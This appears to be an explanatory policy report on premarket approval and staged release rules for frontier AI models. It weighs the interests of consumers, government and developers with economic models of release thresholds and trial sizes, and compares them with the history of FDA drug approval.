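# Approval and release rules for frontier AI: how consumer, government and industry interests are weighed

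## What is an approval rule, and whose interests does it affect?

An approval rule bars a company from selling a product until a regulator has examined test results and agreed to the sale. Governments apply such rules to new medicines, aircraft designs and nuclear reactors. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also applies them to some AI. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that favours approval rules for the most advanced models, says that more than 800 AI-enabled medical devices have FDA approval. Each of those devices does one narrow job. For years, the developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, alone decided whether to release them to the American public.

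That changed in 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), treats these episodes as the start of a licensing system that Congress never authorised. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but others share this view. By December, members of Congress had made three proposals to give the government explicit power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

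This report concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. This definition is relative, so a model can drop out of the category without changing. Lawmakers need firmer definitions, and they have chosen different ones. California's 2025 statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), uses computing power. It covers general-purpose models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The federal definition depends on what a model can do. Under *Executive Order 14409* (2026), in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count, using a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer can therefore work out for itself whether California's rule applies, but it has to ask the government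 whether the federal one does.

Regulators can control a product before it reaches the public (premarket) or afterwards (postmarket), when they can monitor it, demand new warnings or remove it from sale. Approval is a premarket control. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. Firms follow the regulator's testing rules closely because they cannot sell without the results. They also test more than they would by choice, since the regulator usually sets a higher bar for launch than the firm would. Most of the cost of approval therefore lies in the experiments that come before the decision. A company that expects to bring many products to the same regulator also has reason to behave well with each of them.

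### Release rules from weakest to strongest

The lightest rule requires a developer to publish information. In California, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must post a plan for managing catastrophic risk and, by the day it deploys a new model, a summary of its risk assessments. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The developer alone decides whether to release the model. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

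A duty to notify government gives information to officials with legal powers, but leaves the decision to release a model with the developer. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Larger developers must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models that they use only internally.

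Early access lets officials examine the model itself. Under the federal order, developers may give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The public launch may come later. Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a major developer might decline to participate, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the danger.

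The European Union relies on self-assessment against standards for many high-risk uses of AI. The provider must establish before launch that its system conforms to the rules, and in most categories it may decide this itself, using criteria that others wrote.

Under an outside audit, someone other than the developer checks whether the developer has followed the rules. Illinois became the first US state to require one when its governor signed a law in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check their compliance with the law. Because the audit is annual, a model may have been on sale for months before anyone finds a breach. The state attorney general can then seek up to $1 million for a first violation, which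 is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that must be audited. A House discussion draft from June 2026 would also have the government license the auditors. According to *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Rep. Trahan's office, the licensing would be done by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models. The licensed private auditors would be called independent verification organisations.

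A government can require a test before release without requiring approval. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI must evaluate every frontier model before release but cannot block it, and the developer may release the model if CAISI misses its deadline. A staff shortage at CAISI would therefore cause little delay. Under an approval rule, the same shortage would hold up releases, because developers must wait for the regulator to finish. The MONITOR Act, a bill before Congress, would create an approval rule of this kind. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release.

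The government also decides on withdrawal, which comes after release. Withdrawal is the harshest measure for existing users, who lose something they already rely on, and it requires no earlier test. The June action against Anthropic was a withdrawal. Americans lost access to Fable as well, although the Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using it.

That action also changed what the voluntary order meant in practice. OpenAI had seen a competitor lose its newest products before it agreed to limit GPT-5.6, and on 8 July the news outlet Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Critics call this de facto licensing, because companies need government consent in practice though no law requires it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion and objected that nobody, including officials, seemed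 to know what a developer had to show. The government had acquired the veto in Carpenter and Ezell's definition without the known testing requirements, so companies could not tell how to satisfy it. The government completed a framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered.

### What counts as release

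Unlike a drug, which is generally either on the market or off it, an AI model can be released in several ways, with very different risks. The narrowest is access for a few trusted partners. The next is a paid service that runs on the developer's own computers, with safeguards, which are technical and access measures that limit what users can do. The developer can refuse dangerous requests, close accounts and fix faults as they appear. General access opens that service to anyone who signs up. Finally, the developer can publish the weights, the trained parameters that make the model work, for anyone to download. A draft statute by the policy writer Dean W. Ball would put some of these distinctions into law, with separate categories for open weights, open source, hosted services and models that run on a user's own device.

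Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back. Other people have copies on their own machines and can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A regulator can order a developer to shut down a hosted model, but the same order for an open-weight model would stop only the official downloads, not the use of existing copies. A regulator can therefore approve a model now and correct mistakes later only if the model is hosted.

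In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a limited group first and widens access as evidence comes in. GPT-5.6 went from limited preview to government clearance for a broad launch in twelve days. Anthropic divided access differently, with Fable as the publicly available version of Mythos. A rule about "release" therefore has to specify which kind of release it covers. California's statute covers making a model available to a third party, but exempts access whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so a developer can bring in outside testers without triggering the statute's deployment duties.

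### Who gains and who loses

Consumers, government and industry all have a stake in these rules, and each group is divided.

Consumers include the people who want to use a model and the people whom its use may hurt. A drug's side effects fall mainly on the patient who takes it, but the gravest danger from a frontier model is external harm, which falls on people other than the product's buyer and seller. For example, an attacker might use a model to break into a hospital's computers and harm its patients, who, unlike the model's users, had no chance to weigh the risk and accept it. Some institutions belong to both groups. The federal order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate, because a model that finds security flaws is useful to whoever has to repair them. Delaying a model's release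 can protect these institutions or leave them exposed, depending on who else has a comparable model.

Government has at least four roles, and they conflict. It protects the public from attack. It is also a customer. The Congressional Research Service notes that a presidential memorandum of 5 June directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff, so the NSA helps to judge models that its own people may want to use. Government also competes with other states. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on American releases could slow innovation at home and hand foreign sales to Chinese competitors. In countries without leading labs, government also has to secure access to foreign models. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's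 business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, fears a national AI law could cut the country off from the newest models.

Officials are also political actors. The James Madison Institute argues that an administration that can hold up a lab's revenue can extract concessions from it, and that conditions that start out useful may later become limits on speech. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of a president who, before an election, names one party's national committee a trusted partner but not the other's. Published criteria and a right of appeal would narrow these opportunities for abuse, but the federal arrangement of 2026 had no published criteria.

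The leading labs earn most from releasing a strong model early. OpenAI complied with the limits on GPT-5.6 but, as RANE reports, did not want government control of access to become the norm. It has been more supportive of publication duties. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the state laws as the basis for a national standard. Large labs can also absorb compliance costs more easily than new entrants, so a heavy rule may protect them from competition. California's legislators tried to avoid this by reserving the heaviest duties for companies above the revenue threshold.

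Rules that assume a product can be monitored or recalled threaten open-weight developers most, because they can promise neither. Firms that build on others' models depend on a product that may suddenly become unavailable, and Carpenter and Ezell note that these firms often lack the expertise and inside information to test it properly themselves.

### Two kinds of error

A regulator with a veto can make two kinds of mistake. Wrongful approval means allowing a product whose harms exceed its benefits, and wrongful refusal means blocking or delaying one whose benefits exceed its harms. Both depend on the overall balance, so one injury or one disappointed customer does not prove that the regulator decided wrongly. Rule-makers face a similar choice about when to introduce rules. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe an "evidence dilemma": early rules may entrench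 policies that do not work, while late ones may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

Victims of a wrongful approval are usually easier to identify than victims of a wrongful refusal, because they have an injury, a date and a product to blame. Journalists and courts can also trace the approval to an official. People who would have benefited from a blocked product seldom know it. If a hospital loses its records in an attack through a flaw that an unreleased model would have found, the hospital blames the attacker. An official who wants to avoid criticism therefore has a reason to refuse too often, however much weight each error deserves.

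The asymmetry is probably weaker for AI than for drugs. Attackers do not announce which model they used, so some victims of a wrongful approval will never trace their loss to the approval. And when a model is withdrawn, its users know what they have lost. Anthropic's customers had used Fable before 12 June and could name the work it did for them.

### One release, several rankings

Suppose a developer finishes a model called Heron, which writes good software and finds security flaws faster than anything on sale. Its safeguards stop most, but not all, attempts to use it to break into computer systems. The government can hold Heron back for six months of tests ("hold"), let trusted partners use it for two months before a wider launch ("partners"), let the developer immediately offer it as a paid service with safeguards ("service"), or let the developer publish the weights ("weights"). The table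 gives a plausible order of preference for each group, best option first.

| Group | Order of preference | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer who wants to use Heron | Service, weights, partners, hold | The service works today and needs no special hardware |
| Patient of a hospital with old software | Partners, hold, service, weights | Suppliers can repair flaws before attackers have the same tool |
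| Security agency as protector | Partners, hold, service, weights | It has the patient's reasons, multiplied across the country |
| Security agency as customer | Partners, service, weights, hold | It is one of the partners |
| Trade officials | Service, partners, hold, weights | Foreign buyers pay for a service; rivals would get the weights free |
| Elected official | Hold, partners, service, weights | Voters will notice an attack sooner than a delay |
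| Heron's developer | Service, partners, hold, weights | A delay postpones revenue; free weights give the product away |
| New entrant with a weaker model | Weights, hold, partners, service | It can build on the weights, or else gain from a rival's delay |
| Open-weight developer | Weights, service, partners, hold | A ban on Heron's weights would set a precedent against its own |
| Firm that builds on Heron | Weights, service, partners, hold | Nobody can take back a copy that it holds |

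The parties don't all rank the same option first, but none of them ranks trusted-partner access last, which may be part of why staged release appeals to governments and labs that disagree about much else. A security company would like trusted-partner access less if officials left it off the list but included its competitors. The rankings also depend on circumstances beyond Heron itself. If a foreign lab were a month from publishing the weights of a model with the same abilities, six months of tests would give the hospital patient little protection and would keep the hospital's suppliers from using Heron to find the flaws first.

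## How should a regulator weigh early access against possible harm?

A regulator deciding about Heron has to weigh how much each group could gain or lose, not just count how many groups prefer each option, because a hospital patient may lose far more from a bad release than a programmer gains from a good one. Economists do this by putting benefits and harms on a single scale and comparing expected values, which weight each outcome by its probability. Nobody has reliable figures for a real frontier model, but the arithmetic is still useful because it shows which facts would change a decision.

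### The approval threshold

Suppose Heron is either safe or unsafe. A safe Heron brings a benefit b, and an unsafe one does a net harm h, after subtracting whatever good it does along the way. If p is the probability that Heron is safe, releasing it has an expected value of pb − (1 − p)h, while refusing it is worth zero. The regulator should therefore approve when

p > h / (b + h).

With b = 1 and h = 9, the threshold is 0.9. A regulator who thinks Heron is 85% likely to be safe should refuse it, since release has an expected value of 0.85 − 1.35 = −0.5. The threshold depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit. It is 0.5 if the two are equal and 0.99 if the harm is 99 times the benefit. Two people who agree on how likely Heron is to be safe can still disagree about approval because one thinks an accident would be worse.

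In this formula, h is only the harm that release would add. If attackers could do two-thirds of the damage with a rival's model, h falls from 9 to 3 and the threshold falls to 0.75. This assumes that the rival's model would not serve Heron's customers equally well. If it would, b would shrink too.

The threshold also determines how good a safety test has to be. Say the regulator starts with p = 0.8 and uses a test that every safe model passes. If the test catches half of the unsafe models, a pass raises p to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 0.89. That is still below the threshold, so the regulator would refuse Heron whatever the result, and the test would be a waste of money. The test has to catch at least 56% of unsafe models before a pass can change the decision. Drug regulators make a similar trade-off when they decide how strong the statistical evidence from a trial must be.

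### Waiting for a test

So far the regulator has had to decide at once. Now suppose that a perfect test is available, but that it takes up a fraction f of Heron's useful life. If the regulator waits, Heron goes on sale only if it is safe, and only for the time that remains, which is worth (1 − f)pb. An immediate release that nobody can undo is worth pb − (1 − p)h, as before. Immediate release is better only when

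p > h / (h + fb).

If the test takes half of Heron's useful life, the threshold rises from 0.9 to about 0.95. If it takes one month out of twelve, the threshold is 0.99, because the regulator gives up very little by waiting. If Heron is obsolete by the time the result arrives, f is 1 and the threshold stays at 0.9. Slow testing therefore strengthens the case for early release, which a regulator can address by testing faster.

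If the regulator can withdraw Heron after release, it can run the test while the model is available and act on the result. Waiting then has no special advantage, and the threshold stays at 0.9. An irreversible release needs stronger evidence because the regulator cannot act on what it learns afterward.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. In its model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster comes, some industries cannot switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether it will, but each year without one makes it seem less likely. The best policy is to let the new technology spread slowly, starting where it could do least damage, and to speed up once a disaster looks unlikely.

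Their numerical example assumes a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to appear, half of the industries using the technology cannot stop using it, and the damage in each is one to five times its output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. Adoption should be this slow because evidence of safety accumulates slowly, since 20 years without a disaster reduce the chance that the technology is disastrous only from 20% to about 8%.

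In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. They assume that damage grows with the technology's power, so faster growth also brings more harm. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses relatively little of it. The result reverses when the possible damage is small compared with output. The 40 and 60 years describe the spread of a technology through an economy, so they don't show how long a regulator should hold back one model that a better one may soon replace.

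### Learning from use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about a technology's danger at the same speed no matter how few people use it. They defend this as a simplification. The assumption fits hazards that experts can find in a laboratory better than harms that appear only when millions of people use a product in ways its makers did not expect. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that the only way to address AI's risks was "to ship product and learn".

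*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) divides time into two periods and assumes that the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of people who use the product. Under this assumption, the regulator is certain to discover the harm if everyone uses a harmful product in the first period, but waiting is useless if nobody uses it, because the regulator learns nothing.

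Take a reversible release with b = 1 and h = 9, count both periods equally, and let everyone use Heron from the start. In the first half of its life, Heron yields half of pb − (1 − p)h. If it proves harmful, the regulator withdraws it. If it proves safe, which has probability p, the second half yields another half of b. The total is positive when p exceeds h / (2b + h), or about 0.82. It can therefore be right to release a model that fails the simple test of 0.9, because a bad outcome lasts for one period and a good one lasts for two. (The formula in Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign where his own payoffs require a plus, and would give 0.78.)

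If the release is irreversible, the regulator should allow everyone to use Heron at once only when p is above about 0.95. Below that, a smaller first release is better. At exactly 0.9, where releasing and refusing Heron are equally good under the simple rule, the best first release in Gans's model reaches half of the users. Only that half may be stuck with Heron if it is harmful, and the regulator can extend access with more confidence if no harm appears.

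| How the regulator learns of harm | Threshold if release can be undone | Threshold if release cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| From a test that takes half of Heron's useful life | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Only from use, over half of Heron's useful life | 0.82 | 0.95 for everyone at once; a smaller first release can be worthwhile below that |

The table helps explain why people who agree that AI is risky still disagree about delaying release. Someone who expects laboratory tests to find the danger will want to wait for the results, while someone who thinks only real use will reveal it will expect to learn nothing from waiting.

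It also gives a reason to treat open weights differently from a hosted service. A developer cannot publish weights to only part of the public, so it cannot start with a smaller release, although it can offer a hosted version first and watch what happens. Releasing a hosted service is not fully reversible either, because withdrawing it stops further use but does not recover data that an attacker has already stolen with its help.

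Gans argues in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) for small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited, rather than pausing or releasing everything. That leaves open how small the experiments should be and whether developers would choose the right size without being forced to.

### Why a developer releases too early

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a market with one developer, N households and two periods. A household that uses the product gets a value u from it, but the product may also harm the user, for instance by manipulating them into bad choices. Households take this expected harm to themselves into account, so the most they will pay is u minus the expected harm, and the developer charges exactly that.

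Each household's use also does external harm to every household, including those that never bought the product. A user might spread false information with it, for example, or commit fraud. The developer suffers this harm as well, but only as one more victim. It therefore releases the product at once if

expected external harm ≤ u − expected user harm.

A regulator acting for society has to count the harm to all N households as well as to the developer. It wants immediate release only if

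expected external harm ≤ (u − expected user harm) / (N + 1).

Let u = 10, the user harm be 1 and N = 8. The developer's limit is then 9, and society's is 1. If the expected external harm is 3, the developer gains 9 − 3 = 6 from each licence and releases the product to everyone. Society gains the same 9 but bears nine times the harm, so it loses 27 − 9 = 18 on each licence. A developer that is neither reckless nor mistaken, and that agrees with the regulator about every risk, may still find the release profitable.

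Most developers probably suffer less from external harm than this. The revised *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) adds a variable, χ, for the developer's own exposure to that harm. With χ = 1, the developer's limit is still 9 and society's is still 1. With χ = 0, the developer does not suffer at all and releases any product that people will pay for, however much it harms others. Society's limit rises only slightly, from 1 to 1.125, because there is one fewer victim.

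The gap widens if users overlook the harm to themselves. They will then pay 10 instead of 9, and the developer's limit rises to 10, while society's stays the same. A warning label could in principle correct this oversight, but it would not help people harmed by somebody else's use.

### How large should the trial be?

At an expected external harm of 3, an immediate full release is not in society's interest. A trial may still be, because it could show whether the true harm is above or below that average. Suppose the true harm is equally likely to be near 0 or near 6. If a trial shows it is near 0, a full release brings society 9 per licence. If it is near 6, the regulator withdraws the product and avoids a loss of 45 per licence.

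A trial also does harm while it runs, so its size matters. In the model, a trial of m households has a (m/κ)^α chance of revealing the truth, where κ (kappa) is the number of households that would make discovery certain and α (alpha) governs how quickly the chance rises as the trial grows. The regulator weights the second period by β (beta) and the first by 1 − β. Let κ = 4 and α = 0.5, and let β = 0.5 so that the two periods count equally.

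Guerreiro and colleagues calculate the best size from a ratio of what society gains from information to what it pays for it. There is an even chance of a result that permits release, and release is worth 9 per licence, so the expected gain is 4.5 per licence. Each licence in the trial costs 18. The ratio, which they call Λ (capital lambda), is 4.5/18 = 0.25. When the trial is smaller than κ, their formula gives

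m = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)) = 4 × (0.5 × 0.25 × 8/4)² = 0.25.

The best trial covers 0.25 of 8 households, or about 3% (the model allows fractions of a household). Society loses 0.25 × 18 = 4.5 from the trial. The trial's chance of revealing the truth is the square root of 0.25/4, or one in four. If it does, the expected gain across all eight households is 8 × 4.5 = 36, so the trial's expected gain is 0.25 × 36 = 9, against a loss of 4.5.

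A larger trial would be more informative but worse for society. A trial of four households would be certain to reveal the truth, but it would cost 72 and the information would be worth 36, so a regulator who insists on certainty can do more damage than one who runs no trial.

The best trial leads to many refusals. Three times out of four it reveals nothing, the expected harm stays at 3, and the regulator withdraws the product. Half of those products are harmless, so the best available policy refuses a harmless product 37.5% of the time. In this example, a long list of blocked harmless products would not show that the regulator's rule was too strict.

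### Charging for damage

The usual economic remedy for harm to third parties is to make whoever causes it pay. Economists call a charge equal to the damage a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. Liability in court has much the same effect if victims recover all their losses. This remedy seems better suited to AI than approval does, because the regulator can charge for damage after it happens and does not have to predict it.

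This works when the developer and the regulator agree about the risks. The developer expects to pay 24 per licence for harm to the eight households, on top of the 3 it suffers itself. Its expected gain falls from 6 to −18, which equals society's loss. It then chooses the same small trial as the regulator would and withdraws the product in the same cases.

The charge fails when the developer and the regulator disagree about the expected harm. Suppose the developer expects an external harm of only 0.5. It expects to pay 4 per licence, suffer 0.5 itself and keep 4.5, so it releases the product to everyone. The regulator still expects society to lose 18 per licence. The developer may eventually learn from the bill that it was wrong, but by then the harm has occurred. Experts often disagree in this way. Guerreiro and colleagues cite two winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Geoffrey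 Hinton left Google to warn about AI, while Yann LeCun dismissed such warnings as overblown.

A developer may also be unable to pay the full charge. If the charge cannot exceed its revenue, the most it can lose on a licence is the price, 9. Since the harm is equally likely to be near 0 or near 6, the developer expects to pay 4.5, and it releases the product even though it agrees with the regulator about the odds.

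| Charge and beliefs | Developer's expected gain per licence | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| No charge; developer expects a harm of 3 | 9 − 3 = 6 | Releases to everyone |
| Full charge; developer expects 3 | 9 − 3 − 24 = −18 | Runs the trial that society wants |
| Full charge; developer expects 0.5 | 9 − 0.5 − 4 = 4.5 | Releases to everyone |
| Charge capped at revenue; developer expects 0 or 6 with equal odds | 9 − 3 − 4.5 = 1.5 | Releases to everyone |

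The regulator could instead charge for expected harm in advance, using its own estimate. A charge of 24 per licence would stop the optimistic developer from releasing the product to everyone. The developer would still want too large a trial, because it expects good results and so values them more than society does. To correct for this, the regulator would have to adjust the charge to the developer's private beliefs, which it cannot observe. A developer would pretend to be pessimistic if that lowered its charge.

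Approval avoids the problem. The regulator first limits the trial to 0.25 households. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society and bears less of the harm, so each wants a larger trial and will use the whole allowance. The regulator therefore does not need to know how optimistic each developer is. After the trial, it permits a full release if the expected external harm is at most 1, and otherwise orders the developer to withdraw the product. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this gives the best possible outcome in their model, which a flat-rate tax per licence generally cannot achieve. Financial regulators and driverless-car programmes already use similar supervised trials.

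Whether the regulator uses a tax or a limit matters less than having someone other than the developer set the quantity. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that a tax confiscating all revenue from licences beyond the permitted number would have the same effect as the limit.

Damage charges work better than approval rules when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides broadly agree about the risks, and courts can make the responsible company pay. Charges let a developer act on what it knows without waiting for an official who may know less. But making the responsible company pay is hard for frontier AI, because a victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used.

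### When the assumptions fail

The proof that approval is best measures what is good for society by the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator expects a harm of 3 but the developer's figure of 0.5 is correct, a full release would be worth 4.5 per licence, or 36 for the eight households in each period. The rule would still limit the product to a trial, and the trial would probably reveal nothing. The result therefore shows how a regulator can get the outcome it thinks best without knowing what the company believes, but not that regulators judge risks better than companies.

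Real officials may also want to avoid blame. Under the simple threshold, an official who gives harm double weight for this reason acts as if h were 18 and demands a probability of 0.95. A conscientious regulator would apply the same threshold to an irreversible release when a test would take half of the model's life. An outsider who sees only the threshold cannot tell caution from self-protection, which is a good reason to make the regulator publish its estimates of benefit and harm. Officials can also be too lenient, and Guerreiro and colleagues warn that dominant firms may shape the rules to suit themselves.

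The assumption that developers are always at least as optimistic as society may not hold either. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model under a programme called Project Glasswing, which Guerreiro and colleagues cite as a case of a company limiting a release to learn about its risks. If a developer is more cautious than the regulator, a limit on the trial has no effect, and the regulator cannot use an approval rule to widen access, only to restrict it.

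The model also assumes that the disagreement is honest and that neither side knows how harmful the product is. In practice, a developer may have tested its AI system for months before an official sees it. Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, study a regulator who depends on companies for information about a product's effects. They find that competition makes it harder for the regulator to extract that information. As the number of companies and the expected benefit of the innovation grow, the regulator becomes less likely to be persuaded to approve it. They argue that this loss of information can cause competition to discourage innovation in a regulated market. Economists have usually thought that competition encourages innovation, because a monopolist's new product partly replaces its own old profits. If the same loss of information occurs in frontier AI, where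 several companies race to release similar models, a regulator has a strong reason to run its own tests and demand access to the developers' results.

A trial is also useful only if it can reveal the harm. A trial with ordinary customers may soon show that a model misleads its users. But a trial among carefully chosen partners may reveal little about the danger that a criminal will use the model to attack a hospital, because the regulator has excluded the people whose behaviour it needs to predict. Adding more partners would not help much. The regulator would have to hire experts to imitate attackers, and judge from the results how real ones would behave. Harms may also appear slowly. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for early effects that differ from later ones, but a trial that ends before the later effects appear can still give false reassurance.

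For irreversible releases, Guerreiro and colleagues set β, the weight on the second period, to zero. The regulator then permits any product with an expected external harm of at most 1, forbids the rest and runs no trials. This rule is too strict if the developer can limit its first release. In Gans's model, even an irreversible release may provide information about whether to release more widely.

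*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) examines this case in more detail. In its model, society learns both from using a technology and from the passage of time, and nobody can reduce the technology's scale once it has grown. The regulator caps that scale in each period and decides how far to raise the cap as evidence arrives. The company may expand more slowly than the cap allows.

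Their cap gives the best possible guarantee when the regulator does not know what the company knows. At worst, the public does as well as if the regulator had controlled the technology using only its own information. A company that has found a danger may choose to stay below the cap, and the public then benefits from the company's private knowledge. If there are finitely many possible levels of scale, the cap is also the only policy that offers this guarantee across all the companies they consider and that a regulator would never later have reason to abandon. This matters because companies will not take a rule seriously if they expect the regulator to give way.

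Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that a company loses something whenever the public does, even if it loses less. This assumption fails for a developer that suffers none of the external harm and keeps its revenue from a dangerous product. Such a developer would always go as fast as the cap allowed, so the public would gain nothing from what the developer knew.

Their cap can also reflect a benefit of delay that the other models leave out, which is that people can use the time to make a technology less dangerous, for example by developing defences. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that this is no easier once the technology has spread widely. In Heron's case, two months of partner access might then be worthwhile for the repairs to hospital software alone, even if the regulator learned nothing about the model.

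## How does drug approval work, and what has it cost and saved?

Drug regulation is a good real-world test of these models because the FDA has had the power to keep new drugs off the market since 1938. Researchers have quantified both of its possible errors, though critics have disputed most of their estimates.

### Two disasters and two laws

In 1937 a Tennessee company, Massengill, wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid that children would swallow. It dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze, without testing the mixture for safety. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Wax, 1995) reports that 105 patients died. The law did not require companies to test for toxicity before sale. Massengill's only offence was to call the product an "elixir", a name reserved for medicines containing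 ethanol, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

A bill to replace the old food and drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years. According to the FDA's own history, the public outcry reshaped the bill's drug provisions and got it passed. From 1938 a company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but it did not need the agency's explicit consent. The FDA had at most 180 days to object, after which the company could start selling (Peltzman, 1973, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*).

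The next law followed a disaster that happened mostly in other countries. Thalidomide, a sedative that some women took for morning sickness, caused severe deformities in thousands of babies. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence of safety, but the manufacturer had given it to American doctors for experimental use, which the FDA barely regulated. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on a different complaint, that companies were charging high prices for new drugs of doubtful value. Peltzman doubts that Kefauver's remedy would have become law without thalidomide.

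The 1962 amendments required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. They also gave the FDA control over tests on humans and removed the 180-day limit, which had let a drug reach the market if the agency ran out of time. The law was largely about effectiveness, but thalidomide is weak evidence for that requirement because the disaster was about safety and Kelsey had already stopped the drug's sale under the old law.

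### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Suppose a company has a compound that slows pancreatic tumours in mice. After further laboratory and animal tests, it asks the FDA for permission to test the compound in people. The trial can begin after 30 days unless the agency objects, a rule that still resembles the 1938 rule for starting sales. An ethics committee must also approve the trial, and each volunteer must give informed consent.

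In Phase I, researchers usually give the drug to 20 to 100 people to find a tolerable dose. Companies test many drugs on healthy volunteers first, but they usually test toxic cancer drugs on patients, who have some chance of benefiting. In Phase II, researchers give the drug to as many as several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase III typically involves 300 to 3,000 patients, whom researchers assign at random to the new drug or a comparison treatment. An independent committee may look at the results early and recommend stopping the trial if the drug is clearly harmful or clearly better.

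The company then applies for approval. FDA doctors, statisticians and chemists check its data and may reanalyse them, but the agency does not normally test the drug itself. The agency aims to decide within 10 months, or six for a drug that would be a significant improvement, according to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*. In difficult cases it can ask a committee of outside experts to question the company and the agency in public, then vote. The FDA usually follows these votes but does not have to.

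When the FDA approves a drug, it also approves a label stating which patients the drug is for, at what dose and with what warnings. Doctors may prescribe it for other conditions, which is called off-label use. After the drug goes on sale, the FDA collects reports of side effects. It can require new studies, strengthen the warnings or withdraw its approval.

| Step | Who pays | Who sees the data | Who decides |
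|---|---|---|---|
| Animal tests | Company | Company, then the FDA | Company decides whether to go on |
| Permission to test on humans | Company | FDA and ethics committee | Either can block the trial |
| Phases I to III | Mostly the company | Company and FDA; monitoring committee sees early results | Company can stop; the FDA can order a halt |
| Application | Company, which also pays the FDA a fee | FDA, down to individual patients' records | FDA |
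| Expert advice | FDA | Committee and public see summaries | Nobody is bound by the vote |
| Label | Company | Public | FDA, after negotiating with the company |
| Postmarket studies | Usually the company | Company and FDA | FDA decides whether to change the label or withdraw approval |

The public sees much less than the FDA does. Companies have a year after a trial ends to post its results, but *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that they took longer on average. Its database covers 6,763 studies of drugs that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2024.

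For decades the FDA normally expected two successful Phase III trials. Under the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial by luck, and so a one in 1,600 chance of passing two. In February 2026 two FDA leaders announced that one trial plus supporting evidence would be the new default. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) lists animal studies, results for similar drugs and data from ordinary medical practice as possible support. The law had allowed this since 1997, and Kaplan found that since 2017 more approvals had rested on one study than on any other number. The announcement therefore changed the official expectation more than typical practice.

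### Cancer and headaches

All drugs can do harm, so the FDA cannot require them to be harmless. It considers a drug safe if its benefits outweigh its risks for the patients and uses on the label (*Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products*, 2023). That judgment depends partly on how serious the disease is and how good the existing treatments are.

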